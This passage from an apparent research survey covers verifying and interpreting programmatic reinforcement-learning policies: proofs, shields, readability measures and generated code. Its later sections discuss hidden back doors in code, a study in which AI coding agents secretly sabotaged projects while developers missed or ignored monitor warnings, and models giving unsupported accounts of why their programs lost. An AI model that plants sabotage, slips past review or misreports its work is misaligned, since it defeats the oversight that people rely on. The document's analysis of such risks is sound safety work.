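| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | Small changes in the input don't change the action, at five chosen states | None | Under 3 seconds per state |

The proof that the pole doesn't fall covers only ten steps from a nearly upright start, in a simplified version of the physics. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove it for unlimited time, but the equations of motion are nonlinear and the researchers had no equivalent of the ball's return to the top half.

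A policy is stable if it returns the pole to upright. To prove stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and always falls as the system moves, like the height of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Bastani and colleagues found that neither their network nor the tree they extracted from it was stable, even though both earned a perfect reward. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so the policies could let it wobble forever. The researchers had to extract a new tree from a different oracle, a controller computed from the physics.

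Checking robustness, the property in the last row, requires no environment model. For each path in the tree that leads to a different action, the solver finds the smallest change to the inputs that would send the policy down that path. The smallest of these changes is the margin. At the five Pong states, it ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. A large margin means small sensor errors won't change the action, but the action could still be a bad one.

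A proof also doesn't make a policy readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's deep trees are too large for people to work through by hand, although the rules behind any action are always available. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that the trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. A person would struggle to keep track of the 769 nodes that a solver can process in seconds. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

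### Proofs that cover unlimited time

The ten-step limit isn't necessary if the verifier can find an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe states, and every step from inside the set ends inside it. The system therefore stays in the set and never reaches an unsafe state. For example, if a number starts between −1 and 1 and every step halves it, the range from −1 to 1 is an invariant, and the number will never reach 2.

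Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a program and an invariant together. In one of their examples, a pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright and must never reach 90 degrees. They used a trained neural policy as an oracle and obtained this program, where η is the angle and ω is the angular velocity:

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

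If the pendulum leans right and is moving further right, both terms in the program push it left. To prove that the program is safe, a solver searches for a polynomial E(η, ω) that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. The states where E is zero or negative then form an invariant. The user chooses the highest power allowed in E, usually 4, and the solver finds the coefficients.

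If the solver finds no invariant, the program may be unsafe, or E may be too simple to prove that it is safe. The method then picks one starting state and looks for a program that is provably safe from a region around that state, halving the region until a proof succeeds. It repeats this with starting states that no proof covers yet, then joins the programs with "if" statements so that each runs only where its proof applies.

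For an oscillator with position x and velocity y, the program needed only two formulas for the action, 0.39x − 1.41y and 0.88x − 2.34y. Neither is provably safe from every starting state, but the combined program is. This is an example of verification-guided synthesis, in which failed proofs determine what the search does next. The resulting programs are harder to read because each "if" tests whether the state is inside an invariant. In a stricter version of the pendulum task, every such condition is a fourth-degree polynomial with 13 terms. A reader can understand the formulas for the action but will need a computer to find out which one applies.

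### A neural policy inside a verified boundary

Zhu and colleagues use their programs as shields, so the programs don't need to perform as well as the network. At each step, the network proposes an action and the environment model predicts the next state. If that state is inside the invariant, the system takes the network's action. Otherwise it takes the program's action, which the proof guarantees will keep it inside the invariant.

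They tested this on 15 simulated control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven tasks, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows six of the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps to reach a steady state, so lower is better.

| Task | Failures of the network alone | Interventions by the shield | Steps, network with shield | Steps, program alone |
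|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented every failure. It usually added less than 10% to the running time, but added 21% in the oscillator task, where it intervened most. Even there, it intervened in under 2% of the five million steps. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary, because the network's action would have been safe. Using the program alone would have reduced performance, since it was slower than the shielded network in all 15 tasks.

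A shield's invariant shows which states the system will never enter, but the network still chooses nearly every action, so the code doesn't show what the system will do within those limits. The move checker in *AutoHarness* has the same limitation.

The guarantee also depends on the environment model. Zhu and colleagues wrote equations for the pendulum, approximated the parts that weren't polynomials, and treated time as a series of 0.01-second steps. Their method can allow for disturbances such as the curve of a road, but the proof applies only if the disturbances stay within a limit that someone has to estimate. A change in the equipment also requires a new proof. When they made the pole in cart-pole 0.15 metres longer, finding a new shield took 239 seconds, while training one of the large networks in that experiment took at least 1,500 seconds.

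Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, extend this to the training period, when an agent tries out actions and may damage itself or its surroundings. Their method, REVEL, uses a combined policy:

h(s) = f(s) if every state in P#(s, f(s)) lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise

Here f is a neural network, g is a verified program and φ is its invariant. P#(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow from taking action a in state s, whatever the effects of chance. The check has to pass for every state in this set.

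REVEL begins with a safe, human-written program, then repeats three steps. It initialises a network to imitate the program, trains the network by gradient descent with the shield in place, and searches for a new verified program that imitates the improved combination of network and shield. This is PROPEL's cycle with a proof added to the projection. The verifier checks only the programs, because analysing the network would be too slow to repeat during training. The programs are made of linear formulas, and the verifier calculates a range for each variable that is sure to contain every reachable value. This works like the sum of extremes for the accelerator, but it also follows the ranges through the environment.

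A shield that intervenes too often slows down learning, because the agent's experience then doesn't depend on the network's choices. Anderson and colleagues' version of the PROPEL bound includes an extra error term for this, which grows with the probability of an intervention. Updating the shield helps, since a better program can have a larger safe region. In their experiments, REVEL kept training safe in many cases where a standard method for safe reinforcement learning did not, and found better policies than methods whose shield never changes. But REVEL requires P# as an explicit formula that covers everything the environment can do. A builder would have to supply that formula before training, when they may know least about how the system behaves.

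### How neural verifiers compare

Early papers reported a large advantage for programs. Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, to measure a network's robustness at the same five Pong states. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth, while verifying the tree took less than three seconds per state. Verma and colleagues didn't expect any verifier to handle their racing network in a reasonable time. The network had three layers of 600 nodes, and researchers had tested Reluplex only on networks up to 300 nodes wide.

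Kohler and colleagues object that verification times for trees and networks aren't comparable, because the software for each is very different and a slow result may be due to the tool as much as the policy. They therefore timed only networks and linear policies in the same form, using random queries about four simulated robots. Larger networks took longer, but even the largest had hidden layers of only 16 nodes, so these times are weak evidence about networks of a practical size.

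Neural verifiers have also improved much since 2018. The tool α,β-CROWN, which can handle far larger networks than Reluplex could, calculates bounds for each layer of a network on a GPU and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of verifier to prove that neural controllers were stable, including some that relied on another network to estimate the state. In 2018, the only way Bastani and colleagues knew to prove this was to check small regions one by one.

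A policy written as code isn't necessarily easy to verify. An ordinary network without memory performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple comparisons, so a verifier can settle any question about the bounds on its outputs if it has enough time. No general method can do this for Python, whose programs may contain loops with no fixed limit, so a generated Python policy may be no easier to verify than a small network. The racing controllers and small trees are easy to verify because their languages exclude such loops. A builder who wants proofs should therefore choose a restricted language before the search begins.

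Proofs about outcomes require the same environment model whether the policy is a program or a neural network. For a car, that model includes equations for the tyres, which neither a better neural verifier nor a more readable program supplies.

### Proofs for generated code

Language models can now write proofs along with code. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs that the programs meet the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, whose built-in verifier automates much of the proof, and on 27% of those in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. Newer models would probably do better.

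These results don't carry over directly to policies. The tasks were functions such as sorting a list, where the specification concerns only the input and the output. A policy can have specifications of this kind too, such as "this function always returns a legal move", which Lou and colleagues tested but didn't prove. To prove it for chess, someone would have to write the rules of the game formally. If they made a mistake, the proof would only guarantee that moves are legal under the mistaken rules.

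Some generated policies are simple enough for the older methods. Near the top of the swing, Bosio and colleagues' pendulum policy uses only the speed and the sine of the angle, each multiplied by a constant. This is close in form to the linear programs that Zhu and colleagues verified. A similar proof might work in that region, given a model of the pendulum and a polynomial in place of the sine. A policy that combines 32 predictors or processes raw images would be much harder to verify.

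Authors sometimes call programs verifiable without verifying them. *Scheduling That Speaks* says that people can verify and edit its scheduling programs. Its theoretical analysis bounds how far the best program of a given depth can fall short of the best possible policy. This result concerns the class of programs, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the particular program a factory would use.

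### Safety from proved code

Some researchers want to use proofs to make much more powerful AI systems safe. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people should build advanced AI to provably meet human-specified requirements, and that this is the only path to guaranteed control. They propose using AI tools to extract what a neural network has learned, turn it into code, and find proofs about the code. VIPER does something similar on a very small scale.

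Their case relies on a proof being easy to check even when it is very hard to find. A small, trusted program can check each step of a proof mechanically, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI system that wrote the code or the proof. This would be valuable for generated policies, since a builder can't read the generator's reasons for writing them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The pendulum proof has the same three parts, but this framework also covers systems that might run a power grid or advise a government.

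The main objection is that nobody can yet write the specification or the world model for such systems. "The system never causes serious harm" is harder to put into mathematics than "the pendulum never reaches 90 degrees." Even for simple simulated tasks, Kohler and colleagues call designing queries that cover every risk an open problem. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that proofs apply to mathematical models rather than to the world, and that models of complex physical systems won't be accurate enough to support strong guarantees.

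Dalrymple and colleagues accept that both parts are difficult, but see the difficulty as a matter of degree. A world model can include uncertainty and need not describe everything, and AI systems could help people write and check it. A proof based on a cautious model could still be better evidence than tests alone. This seems right for a machine whose physics is well understood and which has a short list of dangerous states, such as a robot arm that must stay out of a marked area.

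The small experiments give reasons to doubt that the approach will soon work for general-purpose systems. Cart-pole has four variables and textbook equations, and Bastani and colleagues still had to settle for ten steps and a linear approximation when they tried to prove that the pole wouldn't fall. Their perfect-scoring policies also turned out to be unstable, which they discovered only because they thought to check. AI tools may make proofs much easier to produce, but that doesn't help with a property that nobody thought to specify.

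Narrower specifications can already be useful. If programs can move a robot only through a primitive with a built-in speed limit, for example, a verifier only has to check that one function, whatever code a language model writes around it. The limit applies to the commanded speed, not the outcome, so the proof requires no world model. Safety would still depend on the motors obeying the command and on someone having chosen a speed that is safe for people nearby.

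## Checking whether people can understand the program

A solver can prove that a policy is safe even if nobody understands its code, but people who have to approve the policy, repair it or object to one of its decisions do need to understand it. Many papers assume that they will because the policy is a program. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis knew of no systematic evaluation of this assumption when they wrote *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023). They suspected that such studies were too costly because they might require skilled programmers as readers.

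### Claims without readers

*Scheduling That Speaks* supports its claim of interpretability with a sample program, an argument that the program's linear conditions are easy to analyse, and an explanation of the program by ChatGPT-4.1, which identified the inputs that mattered most in each condition. According to the paper, factory operators need to understand a scheduling decision before they can trust it, but no operators took part in the evaluation.

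Kohler and colleagues find the same gap in earlier work. For example, Mansour and colleagues proved in 2022 that a small oblique decision tree, whose tests are weighted sums of several inputs, can always solve a certain kind of maze. They concluded that a policy can perform well in mazes and still be interpretable, but their proof shows only that the tree is small, not that people can follow it.

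Some papers use poor measures of how easily a person can understand a policy. Bastani and colleagues counted all the nodes in their trees, although a person who wants to work out one action reads only the nodes on one path. Luo and colleagues (2024) compared how fast neural networks and logical rules ran. Kohler and colleagues object that a network may run faster because of a GPU or an optimized library, neither of which makes it easier for a person to follow.

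### One action or the whole policy

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do. Kohler and colleagues follow Zachary Lipton, who in 2018 distinguished between the effort of computing a single action and the effort of reading the entire policy. One of their sample policies, for the underpowered car in MountainCar, shows why this matters. It gives each of the three actions a score and takes the action with the highest one:

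```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*speed + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*speed - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*speed + 0.054
```

Suppose the car is at position −0.5 and moving right at a speed of 0.03. Anyone with a calculator can work out in a minute that the scores are −0.83 for left, 0.15 for coast and 0.68 for right, so the policy pushes right.

Finding the general rule takes more work. Algebra shows that at position −0.5, the policy pushes left if the car is moving left faster than about 0.009, coasts if it is moving right faster than about 0.067, and otherwise pushes right. So it mostly pushes the car the way it is already going, which builds the swing. These thresholds change with the car's position, and a reader could compute dozens of individual actions without noticing the pattern.

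A large decision tree, by contrast, is easy to follow for a single decision but hard to understand as a whole. The 769-node tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for Pong contains 384 tests. If its branches were all about the same length, finding one action would take eight or nine comparisons, but a reader would have to go through all 384 to learn everything the tree might do. Lipton argues that a compact neural network can be easier to understand as a whole than a very deep tree.

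### Three people and three Karel programs

The most direct human evidence comes from Trivedi and colleagues, who asked three people to improve programs that LEAPS had generated. The participants could program but had never seen Karel's language or the tasks. They had 30 minutes for each of three programs, including time to learn the language and work out what the program did. They first changed up to five statements, then started again with a limit of three. Adding, removing or altering a statement counted as one change.

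The table shows the average return, where 1.00 is the maximum.

| Task | LEAPS program | After three edits | After five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. These averages depend heavily on FourCorner, which started so low that its gains were 200% and 268%. Without it, they would be about 46% and 53%. The returns themselves are easier to interpret. Averaged over the three tasks, they rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five. There were also so few participants that one person could change the result a great deal. The average return of 0.75 on FourCorner had a standard deviation of 0.35, which would fit two people who solved the task completely and a third who gained nothing.

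The edits themselves say something about what the participants understood. The FourCorner program consisted almost entirely of right turns, followed by a single "putMarker". One participant left the turns alone and added two loops and a "move" near the end:

```
REPEAT 4:
    REPEAT 9:
        move
    putMarker
    turnRight
```

This earned the full return, because the robot now walks round the grid and puts a marker in each corner. But the nine steps fit only a grid of that size, and on a larger one the robot would turn before reaching the corner. "While the front is clear, move" would have taken the same number of edits and worked on a grid of any size. The participant clearly understood the program well enough to repair it for this task.

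It's hard to tell how much of this came from reading the programs. Participants could run each version, watch an animation of the robot and compare the new reward with the old one, so they could also have improved the programs by trial and error. They had already worked on each program with five edits before they tried it with three. Trivedi and colleagues correctly point out that nobody could edit a neural policy this way, but the study had no comparison group and participants didn't have to predict what a program would do.

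A better test would show readers the code and a situation they hadn't seen, then ask them to predict the policy's next action. A second group could make the same predictions after watching recordings of the policy without seeing its code. If the first group did no better than the second, reading the code would have added little to their ability to predict what the policy does. The 20 students who told Hu and colleagues that they understood the generated driving and landing policies could have taken such a test in an afternoon.

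### What studies of decision trees found

User studies of classification models, summarised by Kohler and colleagues, give some reason to prefer certain kinds of program. In work by Freitas, Martens, Verbeke and their colleagues between 2010 and 2011, people found decision trees easier to understand than models that use equations, such as linear formulas, oblique trees and neural networks. Lavrač reported in 1999 that size also affects how people judge models of the same type. These models sort cases in fields such as medicine and protein research, so the findings may not carry over to policies, which act many times in a row.

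If they do carry over, several programs in this literature are less readable than they look. The scheduling program in *Scheduling That Speaks* is laid out like a plain "if" statement, but each condition adds up five weighted inputs and a constant, so the program is an oblique tree. The conditions in Qiu and Zhu's maze program are also weighted sums.

Lipton warns against applying any such ranking generally, as do Doshi-Velez and Kim. Interpretability depends on the reader, their purpose, and the researcher's definition. For example, a control engineer would recognise the racing program's PID controllers at once, but most other programmers would need an explanation.

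### Measuring size and running time instead

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues tried to estimate readability automatically. They distilled existing neural policies into about 40,000 smaller policies: roughly 35,000 for classic control tasks such as MountainCar, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The smaller policies were decision trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and small neural networks.

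Kohler and colleagues then converted the policies they wanted to compare into plain Python, with every multiplication and comparison written out in order, a step they call unfolding. They used the time the computer takes to produce an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the file size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Unfolding matters because a library call hides the computation it performs. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same scores regardless of size. After unfolding, larger policies scored worse, as the user studies would suggest.

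The ranking of policy types depended on the measure. Trees did better than neural networks on time, but a network with a similar number of parameters could have a smaller file. These measurements give quantitative support to Lipton's point about deep trees and compact networks.

Simpler policies didn't always earn less reward. In Lunar Lander, Kohler and colleagues could simplify the policy up to a point without losing reward. In Pong, only policies that were simple enough solved the game, perhaps because a small policy is less able to fit accidents in the training data. A neural network gave the best compromise between simplicity and reward in Lunar Lander, and a tree did in Pong, by either measure. None of the policies they tried solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs, compared with 20 for Pong.

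They also checked which features of a task best predict how readable its policies are. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor, with 81% of the predictive weight for running time and 36% for file size. This is partly arithmetic. A linear policy for Seaquest, which has 180 inputs and 18 actions, needs 180 × 18 = 3,240 weights, regardless of how difficult the game is to understand.

These measures can reasonably rank policies of similar form, but they leave out much of what makes code readable. Renaming "track_position" to "x" improves a program's score by making the file smaller, but it also makes the program harder to read. Bosio and colleagues' generator labelled positions as velocities in its program for making the simulated Cheetah run, and that program would score no worse than a correctly labelled one. Loops are also a problem because, as Kohler and colleagues acknowledge, a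 loop's unfolded size changes whenever the number of repetitions depends on the state. A person, however, can understand "while the front is clear, move" as one short idea regardless of the corridor's length.

Their evidence that the measures work is that they agree with the earlier user studies. Nobody read the 40,000 policies.

### Language models as readers

Bashir and colleagues use language models in place of human readers. One model describes the program in ordinary language, and another tries to rebuild the program from the description alone. The LINT score measures how similar the rebuilt program is to the original.

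For example, suppose the first model describes the two-line Karel program as "If there is a marker here, pick it up, and move forward." This doesn't make clear whether the robot should also move when there is no marker. If the second model puts "move" outside the "if", the rebuilt program differs from the original and the score falls. In this case, the low score would point to wording that people also misread.

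Bashir and colleagues tested the score on obfuscated programs, which do the same thing as the originals but are deliberately hard to read. They assumed that people would find these less interpretable. The obfuscated programs did score as less interpretable, both for ordinary programming problems and for programmatic policies.

This is an easy test, though, because obfuscation makes code much harder to understand. A builder usually has to choose between two programs that are both meant to be clear, and a score that detects obfuscation may not separate them. The result also depends on the models. A language model that knows breadth-first search can rebuild it from its name, but a person who has never heard of it learns nothing from the same description. A line-by-line description of the code would also allow a perfect copy without explaining anything, so the score is useful only if the first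 model has to summarise.

Kohler and colleagues also object that querying language models is too inefficient for experiments as large as theirs. This would matter less to someone checking a single program. The larger problem is that a program can be easy for a language model and hard for a person, and Bashir and colleagues' method gives no way to tell when this happens.

### The Pong agent that watched the wrong thing

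A readable policy is most valuable if it lets people find a fault they weren't looking for. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports one in Pong, which researchers had used as a test for years.

Some agents have to express what they perceive as named concepts before choosing an action. A concept can be a property of one object, such as the height of the ball, or a relation between two, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. People can then see which concepts an action depends on.

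The agent was supposed to move its paddle to meet the ball, but it had learned to follow the opponent's paddle. This works in the ordinary game because the opponent keeps its paddle roughly level with the ball, so the score did not reveal the problem. Against an opponent that stayed still or moved differently, the agent would move its paddle to the wrong place.

After finding the fault, Delfosse and colleagues could also correct it by removing the opponent's position from the concepts the agent may use, so that it has to rely on the ball. With a network that receives raw images, it would be hard to identify which part of the input to remove.

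The Pong case is the best argument in this section for readable policies because the researchers found a previously unknown fault that affected what the agent would do in a new situation. But it is a single success, and those researchers had built the agent and knew the game well. We can't tell from it how many similar faults they missed, or whether someone else would have found this one. Finding the fault also depended on having a few clearly named concepts.

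### Fifty thousand lines of chess

Reading a policy stops being practical when it contains thousands of named concepts. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had language models write up to 1,000 small Python functions that each measure something about a chess position. An ordinary learning algorithm then combined the measurements in 500 decision trees to predict how likely White is to win. A single predictor can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code.

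The individual functions are easy to understand. One six-line function adds up the value of both sides' pieces. Another, 51 lines long, measures how close pawns are to promotion by giving each pawn a value of 1 / (1 + steps to promotion), with extra weight for pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. Before the extra weight is applied, a pawn two steps from promotion counts for 1/3 and a pawn five steps away counts for 1/6.

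The whole predictor is much harder to understand. At ten seconds a line, reading its 50,000 lines would take about 139 hours. Each of the 500 trees can be up to 50 levels deep, so one prediction may involve as many as 25,000 comparisons. The predictor becomes a policy if it evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one. Although this policy contains no neural network, no one could work out its next move by hand.

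Poesia and Sampaio therefore use SHAP values to interpret their larger models instead of reading them from beginning to end. SHAP values estimate how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. Researchers also use them on neural networks, but in these models each measurement comes with a description in English.

They demonstrate this with a model of the same kind that had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. It correctly classified every land bird photographed against land in the validation set, but only 84% of those photographed against water. For one land bird that it got wrong, the three most influential measurements were how colourful the centre of the picture was, how blue it was compared with green, and how much of it was green. The descriptions of the last two mention vegetation. These few lines of description showed that the model was judging the bird by its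 background.

The method also found a pattern nobody had asked about. The share of quotation marks that were curly instead of straight was one of the most important measurements in a model that detects AI-written text. Human writers in the data nearly always used one kind throughout, while the AI-written texts often mixed them.

So a person can learn useful things about a very long program without reading most of it. This is closer to searching the program than to simulating it, and the descriptions may be wrong, as the Cheetah policy showed. SHAP values can identify an influential function, but someone still has to read that function to check that its description matches what it measures.

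### Code that models keep editing

The chess code was long but orderly, since each function had the same form and the trees handled everything else. Code that a language model freely revises over many rounds may not stay orderly. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had eight language models write programs to play games such as poker and tank combat against each other. In each of 15 rounds, a model could edit its files for up to 30 turns, and then the programs competed. Only what a model had saved in its files carried over between rounds. The main experiment covered 1,680 tournaments.

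In software projects run by people, the number of files usually levels off once the structure is settled. In CodeClash, it kept growing at almost the same rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and GPT-5 created 21, but OpenAI's o3 created fewer than five. The models never used most of the new files again after the round in which they wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left 18 such files per tournament and GPT-5 left 15. Many of the new files had near-identical names, such as "analyze_round_13_v2.py". For Qwen3 Coder, 59% of files shared the beginning of their name with another file.

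Tidiness had little to do with winning. The three best players overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o3, included both the messiest and one of the tidiest. Yang and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's win rate and the number of files or lines it edited. Selecting programs by score, as nearly all the searches in this report do, therefore can't be relied on to produce readable files.

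These counts measure clutter, which is different from how well a reviewer can understand the program. Many of the leftover files were for analysing past rounds, and a reviewer who knows which file plays the game can ignore them. The models date from 2025 and had no instructions to keep their files in order. A newer model with such instructions might leave much less clutter.

A more serious problem for a reviewer is that the models often couldn't correctly explain why their programs lost. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the records and checked its judgements against those of people on a sample of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about the cause of a loss in more than 17% of rounds overall and in 46% of rounds of the game BattleSnake. Each model outside the Claude family edited its program without evidence to justify the changes in more than 65% of rounds. If a comment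 or note repeats a false diagnosis, a person who reads it will get a plausible but wrong account of why the code was written that way.

Yang and colleagues also let three models read their opponents' programs in Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other in a simulated computer's memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the opponent's code in 99.3% of rounds, and its share of rounds won fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 opened it in only 12.8% of rounds, and its share rose by 7.8 points. Access to the code didn't reliably help, which is a reason for caution about using language models in place of human readers. But Hennes and colleagues found that information about opponents' code helped their generator write better replies, so the benefit probably depends on the game and on how the model receives the code.

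### Is the difficulty in the form or in the subject?

Generated programs can be long, so it is unclear whether code would help people understand a much more capable system at all. Writers on AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have called neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices", referring to the blocks of numbers that hold their weights. Many of these writers conclude that researchers should build AI systems from more understandable parts.

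*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is probably no better alternative to neural networks, because the difficulty of understanding them has little to do with deep learning. Any system that knows as much about the world as a large network would be complicated, since the complexity comes from what the system has learned. Matrix multiplication is at least simple and regular. Researchers have already worked out how some small networks compute their answers, and have found individual units that respond to ideas as specific as Catholicism.

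One objection in the comments on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* was that neural networks do better than more structured approaches only in "blind development", when the builders don't know how to solve the problem themselves, and that people who understood the domain could write something clearer. The reply was that intelligence largely consists of entering an unfamiliar domain and adapting to it. On this view, builders could avoid opaque systems only in the cases where they need intelligence least.

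Other readers accepted part of the argument. One expected that someone could simplify at least some of what a network does, such as arithmetic, for which a short explicit procedure exists. Another suggested that people could accept an opaque model of the world as long as they could read the system's values. A third thought that people could agree to use a more understandable technology even if it worked less well.

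Programmatic policies offer some evidence on both sides. The chess predictor supports the post. Poesia and Sampaio replaced the network with code, but the code needed thousands of lines and a forest of decision trees to predict chess positions well, so the complexity reappeared in a different form. Kohler and colleagues could not solve Seaquest with any small policy, which also fits.

The maze solver that FunSearch found for Rajabpour and colleagues is evidence against the idea that a neural policy is opaque because its task is complex. Their network mostly failed at a task that a few lines of breadth-first search could solve. A short rule exists for mazes but not for chess, and nobody can be sure in advance whether one exists for a new task.

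The post is about general intelligence, but most programs in this field have much narrower jobs. Even if a capable program were as hard to follow as a neural network, its builder could keep the few functions that move a robot short enough to read.

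## Judging what the code leaves hidden about the model that wrote it

A reviewer who understands every line of a generated policy still doesn't understand the language model that wrote it. That model may have left a mistake in the code, or put something harmful there, that the reviewer overlooks. The argument that readable code makes up for an opaque generator has three premises:

1. The code fixes the agent's behaviour.
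2. A reviewer can find everything that matters in the code.
3. The generator does not act again once it has written the code.

If all three conditions are true, nobody has to understand the generator, because whatever it learned in training can affect the world only through text that someone has checked. How fully the conditions are met depends on how often the generator writes new code.

| Premise | Frozen program | Program that the generator regularly rewrites | Agent that writes code at every step |
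|---|---|---|---|
| The code fixes the behaviour | Yes, apart from any neural networks it calls | Until the next version | Until the current program ends |
| A reviewer can find what matters | Perhaps, with one long review | Perhaps, but every version needs a review | Only by reading each program while the task waits |
| The generator does not act again | True | False at every update | False throughout |

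### One program and the next

Inspection works best on a frozen program. Its code determines what the agent will do, provided that it doesn't call a language model or download anything and that any neural perception it relies on works. A reviewer can spend a week reading the code, so the case for relying on inspection depends almost entirely on whether they find what matters.

When the generator regularly rewrites a program, each update can introduce a flaw. Like two skills in a library, two updates can be harmless separately but dangerous together, and reviewers who read only the changed lines may miss the danger. For example, one update might save camera images in a log folder, and another, a month later, might upload that folder to an outside server.

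The argument fails for an agent that writes code at every step. A person who approves one program learns little about the next, which depends on a new observation and on the model's weights. So the rule that links observations to actions over the whole task is still in a neural network.

Reading a code-writing agent's programs is a way of sampling its behaviour. If 5.8% of the programs it writes were harmful, a reviewer who read 50 of them would still find all 50 harmless about one time in twenty (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). A reviewer who has read 50 programs and found no harmful ones can therefore rule out only rates above about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even this assumes that the agent's next situations resemble the earlier ones. Tests of a neural policy are limited in the same ways.

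### Flaws that people planted on purpose

Programmers knew long before language models that reading a program's source code can fail to reveal what the program does. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a login program with a back door that appears nowhere in its source code. The compiler adds the back door when it translates the source code into machine instructions. The compiler's source code looks clean too, because an earlier, altered compiler inserts the same alteration when it compiles the new one. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes it safe to run code from someone you don't trust.

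A coding agent that can change the machine on which it develops a policy might alter a library that the policy imports. A reviewer who reads only the policy wouldn't see the change. A careful reviewer would run the policy on a separate machine, with libraries the agent never had access to.

Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, which began in 2005, wrote short C programs that looked innocent but did something harmful. The flaws were in the source code but hard to notice, and the judges preferred ones that would pass for honest mistakes if found. The 2015 task was to write software for nuclear inspectors that seemed to check whether a warhead was real but could be made to accept a fake.

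The contest shows that skilled people can hide a flaw in a short, tidy program, but not how often reviewers miss one. C also gives authors more places to hide flaws than most policy languages do. The version of Karel without variables or subroutines, for example, leaves very little room for them.

### How often reviewers find them

Reviewers find more flaws when they know what kind to look for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a code change with two planted security flaws. Participants told to look for security problems were eight times as likely to find the flaws as those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when tailored to the two flaws.

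This is encouraging when a builder can anticipate the flaw. A reviewer of a robot policy could check specifically whether the program exceeds a force limit or sends data elsewhere. But a type of flaw that nobody thought to ask about would get a less attentive review.

A more recent study, *Coding With "Enemy"*, had over 100 developers work with AI coding agents that were secretly trying to sabotage the project. According to the RDEL newsletter's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, developers committed the malicious code in 83 of the 88 sessions without an automated monitor, although 86% of all participants reported a security-related background. In other sessions, a language model monitored the work and displayed security warnings. RDEL reports that the monitor detected the sabotage but developers ignored its warnings.

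These developers spent five hours building an app and probably paid less attention to each line than a dedicated reviewer would, so their results are a poor estimate of how well a formal audit would do. But many people who use coding agents work much as they did, and a builder who develops a policy with an agent shouldn't count that work as a review.

### More code for each reviewer

Language models also increase the amount of code people have to check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI tools. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

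| Measure | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

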